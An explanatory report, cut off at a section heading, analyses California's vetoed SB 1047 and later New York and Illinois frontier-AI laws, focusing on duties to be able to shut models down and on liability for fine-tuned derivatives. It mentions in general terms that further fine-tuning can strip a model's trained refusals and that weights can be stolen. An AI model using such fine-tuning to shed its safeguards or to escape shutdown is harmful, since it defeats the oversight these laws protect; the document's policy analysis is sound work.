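# US state frontier AI safety bills: shutting models down and liability for fine-tuned versions

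## Which state bills are at issue, and what do their basic terms mean?

Since 2024, legislators in several US states have tried to regulate the companies that develop frontier models. These are artificial intelligence (AI) models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and analysis, and are among the most capable of their time. The bills address rare but very large harms, such as a biological attack that a model helped someone prepare, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or serious damage by a model that its developer no longer controls. Congress has passed no comparable statute.

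The dispute first centered on California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Much of the argument was about two provisions, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and made them answerable, within limits, for versions of it that other people had modified. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws of a different design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an overview by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that Newsom signed an order in September 2026 that revived parts of SB 1047.

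California's choices are unusually important because so much of the AI industry is there. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the state has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies.

### Training, weights and compute

A frontier model's behavior develops through training instead of being written by hand. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the process. A model consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model. When the model's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths slightly to improve the next output. After a great many adjustments, these numbers encode whatever the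 model can do.

SB 1047 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a model weight in almost identical words, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The legally important feature of weights is that they are data, so people can copy, send or steal them like any other computer file. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

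Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual legal threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The smallest data-center installation that SB 1047 counted as a "computing cluster" could perform a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Actual training would take longer because real runs fall short of the theoretical maximum.

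Legislators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Its practical advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, while capabilities can be tested only afterward. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a draft of the law that California later enacted, lists this kind of early certainty among the factors the state's Attorney General was to weigh when revising the threshold. Another factor was whether outsiders could verify that a developer had crossed it.

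Training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of a model's capability. Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements have come increasingly from work done after the initial training run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from size. The Illinois General Assembly partly allowed for this by counting the developer's own later training of a model toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the compute the model uses to answer questions.

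Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, which changes the model's weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a small company might adapt one to a language that the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning can cost far less than the original training. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the outputs of a stronger model.

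The same technique can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This refusal behavior is stored in the model's weights, so further training on harmful examples can undo it.

A downstream modifier is any person or company, other than the original developer, that changes a model after its release. A modifier can make a model considerably more capable without changing its weights, by connecting it to search engines, databases or software that lets it plan and act over many steps. So a legislator who wants to assign responsibility for "modified" models has to decide which changes count, and how much change makes the result the modifier's own model.

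### Who holds the weights

Most people use frontier models over the internet, sending requests to computers that the developer owns or rents and getting answers back. The model's weights stay on those computers. A developer that serves a model this way can watch for misuse, correct a flaw for all users at once, cut off a customer, or shut the model down.

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer usually withholds the training data and code, though people often call such models "open source." After release, the developer cannot shut down the copies that others have downloaded. Websites that host the files can remove them, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else saved or reposted. The developer can also publish a corrected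 version but cannot make anyone install it.

This difference affects both disputed provisions. A developer can switch off only what it controls, so a duty to be able to shut a model down has far more effect on a hosted model than on copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. Anyone with the weights can alter them, so the developer of an open-weight model could be held liable for changes that it did not make or approve and may never hear about.

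A developer can sometimes still shut down a model that someone else has modified. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online interface. The customer supplies the data and gets a model that behaves differently, but the developer keeps access to the altered weights and can turn the model off. A developer can also lose control of a model that nobody else has modified. If a hacker steals weights that a company never meant to release, the company cannot recall them, just as it could not if it had published them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they judged that current security may not withstand sophisticated attackers.

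Openly releasing a model's weights creates risks, but it also lets researchers who could not afford to train a frontier model study one closely, and it lets a clinic or law office run a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so both the benefits and the risks involve capable models. They wrote that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

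### Four kinds of legal rule

Arguments about these bills often go wrong because people run together rules that work quite differently.

A duty to have a capability requires a company to be able to do something, even if it never does it. SB 1047 would have required a developer to put in place, before training began, the means to carry out a prompt "full shutdown."

A duty to disclose requires a company only to tell the public or a regulator something. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to state whether they retained the ability to shut down a model under their control. The committee stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the amendment would not require developers to maintain that ability. A developer that could not shut down its model would have violated SB 1047 but could have complied with the amendment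 by saying so.

A ban on release forbids a company to put a product into use under certain conditions. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from making a model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm." The bill defined this as mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or harm of comparable gravity, brought about in specified ways. The later state laws use the term "catastrophic risk" and set their own figures. Such a ban requires someone to judge the risk before any harm occurs.

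Liability after harm lets a court make a company pay for damage that has occurred. SB 1047 would have allowed the Attorney General to sue a developer whose violation of the act killed or injured someone or damaged property. The civil penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million on a $100 million training run, and other damages could have been added. The developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of the act's duties, several of which required reasonable care, the legal term for the precautions a careful person would take in the circumstances. The same penalty would also have covered violations that had not yet hurt anyone but posed an imminent threat to public safety, so it was not purely liability after harm.

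The choice among these rules matters a great deal for an open-weight model. A duty to be able to stop the copies under the developer's control has almost no effect once people start downloading the model. A ban on release applies at the last point when the developer can still make a decision. Liability for the copies can last for years. Disclosure leaves the release decision with the developer but gives others a chance to object.

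A shutdown order is a government's command that a developer stop a model, whereas a shutdown capability is the developer's own means of stopping it. A state could require the capability without claiming the power to give the order. Claiming the power without requiring the capability makes less sense, because an order accomplishes nothing if the developer has no means of obeying it.

### From bill to law

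In California, as in most states, a bill that passes both houses of the legislature goes to the governor, who can veto, or reject, it. A vetoed bill dies unless two-thirds of each house vote to override the veto. SB 1047 passed the Assembly on August 28, 2024, and the Senate the next day. The governor vetoed it a month later, and the legislature did not override the veto.

By custom, New York's governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will promptly pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, that rewrites the first on terms they have agreed. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law this way. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and the amendment she signed the following March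 contains the final law. Commentary from 2025 therefore often describes provisions that developers will never have to follow.

An executive order is an instruction from a governor to the state's own agencies. Executive Order N-9-26 gave California's Government Operations Agency until November 16, 2026, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and the agency issued its report two days after that deadline. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report consists of recommendations, so it does not bind any company.

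| Date | Instrument | What happened | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | California SB 1047, Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Governor Newsom vetoed it | Never |
| September 2025 | California SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Governor Newsom signed it | Since 2026 |
| December 19, 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it, then signed the chapter amendment on March 27, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
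| July 6, 2026 | Illinois SB 315, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Governor JB Pritzker signed it | From January 1, 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 |
| September 18, 2026 | California Executive Order N-9-26 | Governor Newsom issued it to state agencies | Immediately |
| November 18, 2026 | California report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | The governor's office published its recommendations | Not a law |

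As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the six bills that places duties on developers. The New York and Illinois laws will also do so from January 1, 2027, unless the federal government intervenes. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers.

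## What did California's SB 1047 require developers to be able to shut down?

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to stop training a covered model and shut down every copy they controlled, including modified copies. It did not require anyone to be able to shut down copies outside the developer's control. The first draft did not clearly include that limit, and some of the best-known objections to this "kill switch" are about drafts that legislators later rewrote.

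### Which models the duty covered

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed counted a new model as a covered model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million, as reasonably estimated by the developer using average cloud prices when training began. A large enough fine-tuning run on a covered model could also produce a new covered model, with its own developer.

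The two tests are equivalent when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. Below that price, a model would reach the compute threshold before the cost threshold. At half that price, a developer could have used up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the act applied. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute figure by regulation, but not the dollar figure, which would have risen only with inflation.

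Legislators were writing the shutdown requirement for the next generation of models, because no known model was yet large enough to be covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June, developers had trained the most advanced existing models using roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold.

### What the developer had to do

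SB 1047 defined "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model "controlled by a developer," and the operation of all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer." Derivatives included unmodified copies as well as altered models, so the developer had to be able to shut down an exact copy on another company's server only if the developer controlled that copy.

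The developer had to have the shutdown capability in place before initial training began. Training was one of the things it had to be able to stop, so a capability built afterward would have come too late for a model that became dangerous during training. The developer had to be able to act "promptly," but the act set no specific time limit.

The bill also prescribed no specific way of performing a shutdown, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's backers, stresses. The Assembly committee had explained in June that a developer could build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, without putting anything in the model itself. A company that serves its model from its own data centers might therefore need little more than a reliable procedure for taking the relevant machines offline.

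SB 1047 also required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training that described in detail the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. The developer chose those conditions, but it then had to implement the protocol as written and put senior staff in charge of compliance. A developer that didn't carry out a shutdown when its own conditions were met would have broken the act.

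A developer could have tried to avoid ever having to shut a model down by writing a trigger so extreme that it would never occur, but the act gave it some reason not to. In judging whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. The developer also had to publish the protocol, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. But the act did not expressly require developers to rehearse a shutdown, so the auditor might have had only documents to review.

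SB 1047 required developers to take into account, "as appropriate," the risk that shutting down a model or particular derivatives of it would disrupt critical infrastructure. If a hospital network or an electric utility had come to depend on a model, for example, suddenly turning it off could endanger the people the bill was meant to protect. The clause did not forbid a disruptive shutdown or specify how much disruption was too much.

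### The second switch, at the data center

SB 1047 placed a separate duty on companies that operate large computing clusters, since many developers train their models on rented machines. When a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models under the customer's control.

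This duty was broader than the developer's in one respect. Once a customer used enough computing, the operator had to be able to cut off all the models the customer was training or running there, including those too small to be covered models. The duty could therefore have applied to a downloaded or stolen model that the original developer had no means of stopping. But running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so a customer could run a dangerous copy without using enough to trigger the duty.

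The operator also had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and keep compliance records for seven years. The maximum penalty was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called it unreasonable to make operators build a "kill switch" for emergencies and predict whether a prospective customer intended to "deploy" a covered model (CalChamber, 2024). Under the final text, operators instead had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, which is easier to infer from the size of an order for computing time. The final text also dropped the reference to an emergency and did not specify when an operator had to use the switch.

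### Whether the state could order a shutdown

The final act did not give any official a specific power to order a shutdown. In a suit over a violation, the Attorney General could ask the court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. If a developer had trained a covered model without any way to stop it, a court could have ordered the developer to build one. If the developer had released a model in breach of the act, the court could perhaps have ordered it to take the model offline. In either case, the Attorney General would have needed a violation to sue over, even if the model was dangerous.

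Earlier drafts were more explicit. The April 2024 version would have let a court order the full shutdown of a covered model, or the deletion of the model and its weights. It also would have required a new state office to issue guidance on which AI events might qualify as a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. The final act dropped all of these provisions. But it also removed a limit on injunctions, which the April draft had allowed only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final act kept a similar condition only for the large civil penalties against developers.

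### How the definition changed

The bill's original definition was much looser. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer within the "custody, control, or possession of a person." That included computers provided remotely by agreement, such as rented servers.

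The problem was the phrase "a person," which the bill defined to include any individual or company. The phrase could be taken sympathetically to mean the developer that owed the duty, but read literally it meant anyone who had the model, so a developer would have needed a way to shut down the model on strangers' computers. The April draft kept the same wording.

The February version also had no cost threshold. A model could qualify by being trained with 10^26 operations or by performing similarly to a model trained with that much computing in 2024. As training methods improved, smaller and cheaper models could have reached that performance, so the duty might eventually have applied to companies with far less money than today's leading developers.

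On June 5 the California Legislature replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster, and added the $100 million test. It also excluded models obtained under a license that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor negotiated separately. This describes an ordinary open license, which anyone can accept by downloading the files. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* links the exclusion to a worry among supporters of open models that only a closed model could meet the shutdown requirement. CalChamber found the exclusion difficult to interpret and insufficient.

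Two weeks later the Assembly committee proposed a simpler test based on control, under which licenses no longer mattered. Its draft defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of three items: the training of a covered model, a covered model, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer." A developer that could halt only its training run might therefore have claimed to comply. The control limit also applied only to derivatives, not to the model itself. By August 22 the Legislature had corrected both points, requiring the developer to be able to stop "all" the items and adding the control limit to the model itself.

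The committee's amendments also widened the shutdown duty by abolishing the "limited duty exemption," a change that drew less attention. In earlier drafts, this exemption let a developer skip the shutdown capability if it could show, to the standard the draft set, that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The committee removed it partly because developers would have had to make that judgment before the model existed. Under the final text, the duty covered fewer copies of each model but applied to every covered model.

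### Four cases under the final text

The simplest case is a model that only its developer hosts. The whole definition applies, so the company would have to be able to stop a training run, the public service, copies its own staff use, and versions that customers have fine-tuned through its online interface. This would probably still be true if the company rented its servers, since it would still decide what ran on them. If it used enough rented computing, the cluster operator would also have to be able to stop the model.

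It is much harder to say whether the shutdown duty covered a copy hosted by a business customer, because the act never defined "controlled." Suppose a bank runs the model on its own machines, but the software needs a new digital key from the developer every day. The developer can stop the copy by withholding the key, so a court would probably have found that it controlled the copy. Now suppose the bank holds the complete weights and the developer has only a contractual right to end the license. The developer can demand that the bank stop and sue if it refuses, but it cannot stop the model itself. If that contractual right counted as control, the developer would have needed a faster, technical way to stop the model, because a lawsuit does not produce a prompt shutdown. If it did not count, the developer could have reduced its shutdown duty by giving customers more independence, which is an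 awkward incentive for a safety law.

The shutdown duty would not have required a developer to shut down a thief's copy of stolen weights, because that copy is outside the developer's control. The developer could still shut down its own copies, but that would not protect anyone from the thief. Other parts of the act dealt with theft. Before training, the developer had to put in place reasonable protections against unauthorized access, including by well-resourced attackers known as advanced persistent threats. If a theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, the developer had to report it to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

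The *Section-By-Section Summary* also says the shutdown requirement does not cover copies of openly released weights held by other people, because the developer does not control them. The statutory wording supports this, since a downloaded copy is a derivative that the developer cannot stop. The developer would have needed the same shutdown capability as any other developer before release, and afterward the ability to stop any further training and any copies it was still running itself.

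### Would the duty have ended open release?

Opponents argued that the shutdown duty would have made it impossible to release a frontier model openly. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers lose control of a model once third parties have downloaded it. A developer could therefore never meet a requirement to be able to halt all derivatives of an open model. Because the capability had to exist before training, a developer could not lawfully have begun to train a covered model that it meant to release openly. Open models would have had to stay below the threshold for covered models, which is why the Alliance wrote that the bill seemed intended to freeze open-source development "at the 2024 level."

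Each step follows if the duty extends to copies outside the developer's control, as it did on a literal reading of the February and April drafts. The Alliance was writing about a draft that still contained the limited duty exemption, so its statement came before the Assembly committee's rewrite. It was reasonable then to ask the bill's author how anyone could comply, and the amendments suggest that he and his colleagues took the question seriously.

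The argument does not work against the final text, because a developer that had released its weights could have met the shutdown duty by being able to stop its own training and its own copies. *Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal to House Democrats who had criticized the bill, says the duty did not extend to models outside the developer's control. The Assembly committee had assured the open-source community more bluntly in June that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch."

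Besides the hosted copies discussed above, another source of uncertainty was that the definition referred to control by "a developer" rather than "the developer." If one company released a model openly and a second company that had trained its own covered model ran a copy, the second company would also have been "a developer." Read literally, the bill would then have required the first company to be able to shut down the copy on the second company's machines. A court would probably have rejected such an odd result, but the legislature could have prevented the problem by changing "a" to "the" and defining "controlled."

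Critics also feared that the bill would discourage open release even where it did not prohibit it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that opponents worried companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability, leaving nothing to build on for startups that could not afford to train a model from scratch. In response, Wiener promised to change the language on shutdown and fine-tuning. After the July amendments, Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* still predicted that large open models would be hard to develop or use in California, because developers would have to prevent downstream modifications.

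The final shutdown clause gives little support to this fear, since it did not require developers to shut down copies they had released and no longer controlled. Similarly, the duty to protect against unsafe modifications covered only those derivatives that the developer controlled. A company worried about an open release would have had more reason for concern about the duty to take reasonable care, before release, to implement safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. That duty was not limited to derivatives the developer controlled.

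## Who answered for a fine-tuned model under SB 1047?

Under SB 1047, responsibility for a fine-tuned model depended on how much computing power the fine-tuning used. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties as a company that had trained one from scratch. Anyone who did not meet both thresholds was not a developer and, according to the bill's sponsors, had no duties. In that case, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over what the modified copy might do.

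The bill's supporters and most outside commentators described the rule this way. But the final bill's definition of derivatives fits that description badly, because it seems to leave out the cheapest fine-tunes.

### Passing both thresholds

A modifier was covered only if the fine-tuning reached the compute threshold and exceeded the dollar threshold. As with original training, the bill based the cost on average cloud prices, so a company that owned its chips could not avoid coverage by citing its low running costs.

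If computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million and 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. At that price, the compute threshold is harder to reach than the cost threshold.

| Cost of fine-tuning | Operations | Reaches 3 × 10^25? | Exceeds $10 million? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5 × 10^24 | No | No | No new covered model; the wording leaves it unclear whether the copy is a derivative |
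| $15 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | A derivative of the original model |
| $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | A new covered model, with the modifier as its developer |

When computing costs less than about 33 cents per 10^18 operations, the $10 million threshold becomes harder to exceed than the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. At 25 cents, someone modifying a model would have to use more than 4 × 10^25 operations to count as a developer. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, expected prices to fall that far by January 2027.

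Only fine-tuning counted toward the thresholds. A company that spent $50 million connecting a covered model to databases and software tools would not become a developer, even if this made the model far more capable, because the company had not adjusted the weights.

The act had no rule for adding together several modifiers' fine-tuning. If two companies each fine-tuned the same model with 2 × 10^25 operations, one after the other, neither reached the threshold. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this was deliberate, since a modifier may not know how much fine-tuning an open model received before its release. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting a run to stay below the threshold.

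A modifier that passed both thresholds became the developer of the new model, but the original developer kept some responsibility. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that responsibility "switches over" to the modifier, which slightly oversimplifies the final text. Before training its own model, the original developer had to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use that model to "create another covered model" in a way that could lead to a critical harm.

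### How the threshold entered the bill

The first drafts of SB 1047 counted any modified copy of a model as a derivative, however much work had gone into it, and excluded only "entirely independently trained" models. On June 5, 2024, the California Legislature added a threshold, so that a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original.

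A modifier could apply that rule only if it knew the original figure, which developers often keep secret. The June draft therefore required developers that made fine-tuning possible to give modifiers enough information to tell whether they had exceeded the threshold. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* interpreted this as telling people the number of operations so they could divide by four.

Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the two rules set the same threshold. For one trained with 10^27, the percentage rule would have required 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than eight times the fixed figure. As original models grew, the fixed rule would therefore have moved responsibility to modifiers after less computation relative to the original training.

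The committee doubted that even this was early enough. It estimated from leaked figures, which it treated with caution, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the training data. The original developer would have had to answer for the model's safety after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computing, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible." Its remedy was to let a state regulator revise the compute threshold from 2027.

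The committee's rewrite also extended the developer's main duties to derivatives. Earlier drafts had exempted derivatives from most requirements without limiting the exemption to those belonging to someone else, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy.

The $10 million floor was added last, in the August amendments. Calvin presented it as protection for the open-source community, because no agency could lower it. Even if the Government Operations Agency changed the compute threshold, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model would not have become a developer under the bill.

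The European Union later adopted a test closer to California's abandoned percentage rule. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act if it uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original, whatever the modification costs. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the EU threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, almost the same as SB 1047's. For a model trained with 10^27, it is about 3.3 × 10^26, eleven times SB 1047's. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of the compute threshold that applies to that type of model. The new provider's duties cover only its modification, whereas SB 1047 would have given a large modifier the full duties of a developer.

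### The cheap fine-tunes that the definition seems to miss

The final act listed four kinds of derivative: an unmodified copy, a copy with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, and a fine-tuned copy within certain limits. Under section 22602(f)(3), a fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this includes a copy fine-tuned for $15 million but not one fine-tuned for $5 million, and most fine-tuning costs far less than either.

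The $10 million condition in the definition of a derivative looks like a drafting mistake. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin* (2024) explains that in July, every fine-tune below the compute threshold was a derivative, whatever it cost. The August amendments then added the same $10 million condition to the definitions of a new covered model and of a derivative. In the covered model definition, the condition spares small modifiers, as the sponsors wanted, but in the derivative definition it excludes small fine-tunes from the category meant to hold them. The clause was in the August 22 text, and the California Legislature left it unchanged in the version it sent to the governor.

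Once falling prices brought the cost of 3 × 10^25 operations below $10 million, no fine-tune could have met both conditions, so the clause would have covered nothing until the agency raised the compute figure. Even without the misplaced cost condition, some fine-tunes would have met neither definition. At 25 cents per 10^18 operations, a run of 3.5 × 10^25 operations costs $8.75 million, which is too little for a new covered model, but the run uses too much computing for a derivative.

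Law firms described the clause in incompatible ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeats its literal wording. Pillsbury (2024) omits the cost condition and lists any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) states that a fine-tuned derivative needed *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations, which reverses the bill's wording. The sponsors' side took the broad view: the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as a copy or modified version, and Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million.

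Because of the veto, no court ever interpreted the clause, so any answer is only a reading of the text. A cheap fine-tune could still fall under the act in at least three ways.

One reading treats a slightly modified copy as still being a covered model. The definition depends on how much computing went into training a model, and the copy is still the product of the original training run. Its developer would be the company that performed the "initial training," not the modifier. But on this reasoning an unmodified copy is also a covered model, so the legislature would not have needed to list copies as derivatives. Courts are usually reluctant to read a statute in a way that makes part of it redundant.

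The category of copies combined with other software might also cover some fine-tuned models. The clause on fine-tuning refers to "a copy of a covered model that has been fine-tuned," so a copy apparently remains a copy after fine-tuning. A company that builds its $5 million fine-tune into a customer-service program has combined that copy with software, while someone who posts only the weights online has not. Whether the act applied would therefore depend on whether the model was combined with other software, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

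The most convincing answer relies on the unmodified copy that anyone fine-tuning an open-weight model must first download. That copy is a derivative on any reading, so the modified copy doesn't have to fit either definition. If the modifier then caused a catastrophe, a court could ask whether the original model or the downloaded copy "materially enabled" it. The act also required courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes. A developer would therefore have been unlikely to escape responsibility for a disaster just because the fine-tuning was cheap.

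The gap would have mattered more for duties that applied to particular copies, such as being able to shut down the derivatives a developer controlled. A company hosting thousands of inexpensive fine-tunes for its customers could have argued that they were not derivatives. None of these readings would have made the small modifier a developer.

### What the original developer had to do

The developer's responsibility for modified copies began before training, when it had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a testing procedure to evaluate whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications." The act defined that term broadly enough to include fine-tuning, whatever it cost, as well as giving the model tools or data and removing its safeguards.

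This is a demanding test for an open-weight model. Because others could train away the model's refusals, a developer would have needed to find out what the model could do without them, not just whether its own version refused to help with a weapon. The June 5 draft specified that the tests include fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. The final act dropped that instruction and let developers choose their method.

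The developer had to take reasonable care over safeguards before release. It also had to take reasonable care that investigators could trace a derivative's actions, and any resulting critical harms, to that derivative. The act required this only "to the extent reasonably possible," which is sensible because someone who downloads a copy can alter it and remove identifying marks.

SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm also covered risk from the model's derivatives. The developer of a hosted model could reduce that risk by monitoring users and restricting what they could fine-tune. A developer about to publish weights had to rely on safeguards built into the model or on excluding material from the training data.

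Other duties were narrower. A developer had to report safety incidents affecting its covered model or derivatives it controlled, but not every incident involving derivatives controlled by others. It also had to reevaluate its safeguards each year. As long as the model remained in public or commercial use, a senior officer had to sign an annual statement assessing the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause.

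### Harms that did not count

The act excluded three kinds of harm from its definition of critical harm, and each bears on modified models.

Harm caused by information did not count under SB 1047 if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information from sources other than a covered model or a derivative. If a modified model recited a chemistry textbook, its developer would not have been responsible for what a reader did next. Calvin explained that the words "ordinary person" kept the exclusion from applying to material that only specialists could find and use. He gave the example of a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon, which the bill would still cover.

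This exclusion replaced a much wider one in the June 5 draft, which counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model." The Assembly committee objected that the draft might not cover a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife.

The act's definition of critical harm also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause the harm. If a criminal used a fine-tuned model only to translate the menus of a hacking program that already worked, the resulting damage would not have counted.

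The broadest exclusion covered harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's actions. Calvin's example was a malicious modifier who could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. The word "storage" suggests that a developer might have had to answer for a catastrophe involving weights stolen from its servers.

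The act's exclusions differed in how they treated rival models. Suppose an attacker fine-tuned one company's open model to obtain dangerous instructions that a competitor's covered model would also have supplied. The open model's developer could not rely on the exclusion for public information, which did not count covered models as alternative sources. It could still argue that its release made no difference, since the attacker would have used the competitor's model. The act did not define "materially enabled," so it is hard to know whether a court would have accepted that argument.

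### How a court would have judged reasonable care

A catastrophe involving a modified model would not by itself have proved that the developer had broken the law. For the duties that required reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with those of similar developers, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

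The act called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive," so a developer could not win just by having a protocol as good as everyone else's. If the whole industry ignored an obvious method of removing safeguards, a court could still have found it careless. Developers also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, though they did not have to follow that guidance.

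In a case about a fine-tuned model, most of the evidence would therefore have concerned the period before release. For example, someone might have spent $50,000 stripping the safeguards from an open model and then used it in an attack on a power grid. The developer would have had a good defense if it had tried the same kind of fine-tuning before release, found little dangerous ability and recorded the results, even though its finding turned out to be wrong. Its defense would have been poor if it had tested only the unmodified version.

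The ban on release is stricter on its face, because the test is whether the risk was unreasonable, with no mention of care. A developer might have tested conscientiously and still released a model that a court later considered too dangerous. The two standards would probably have overlapped heavily in practice, but the act did not make careful testing a complete defense.

### Penalties, damages and contracts

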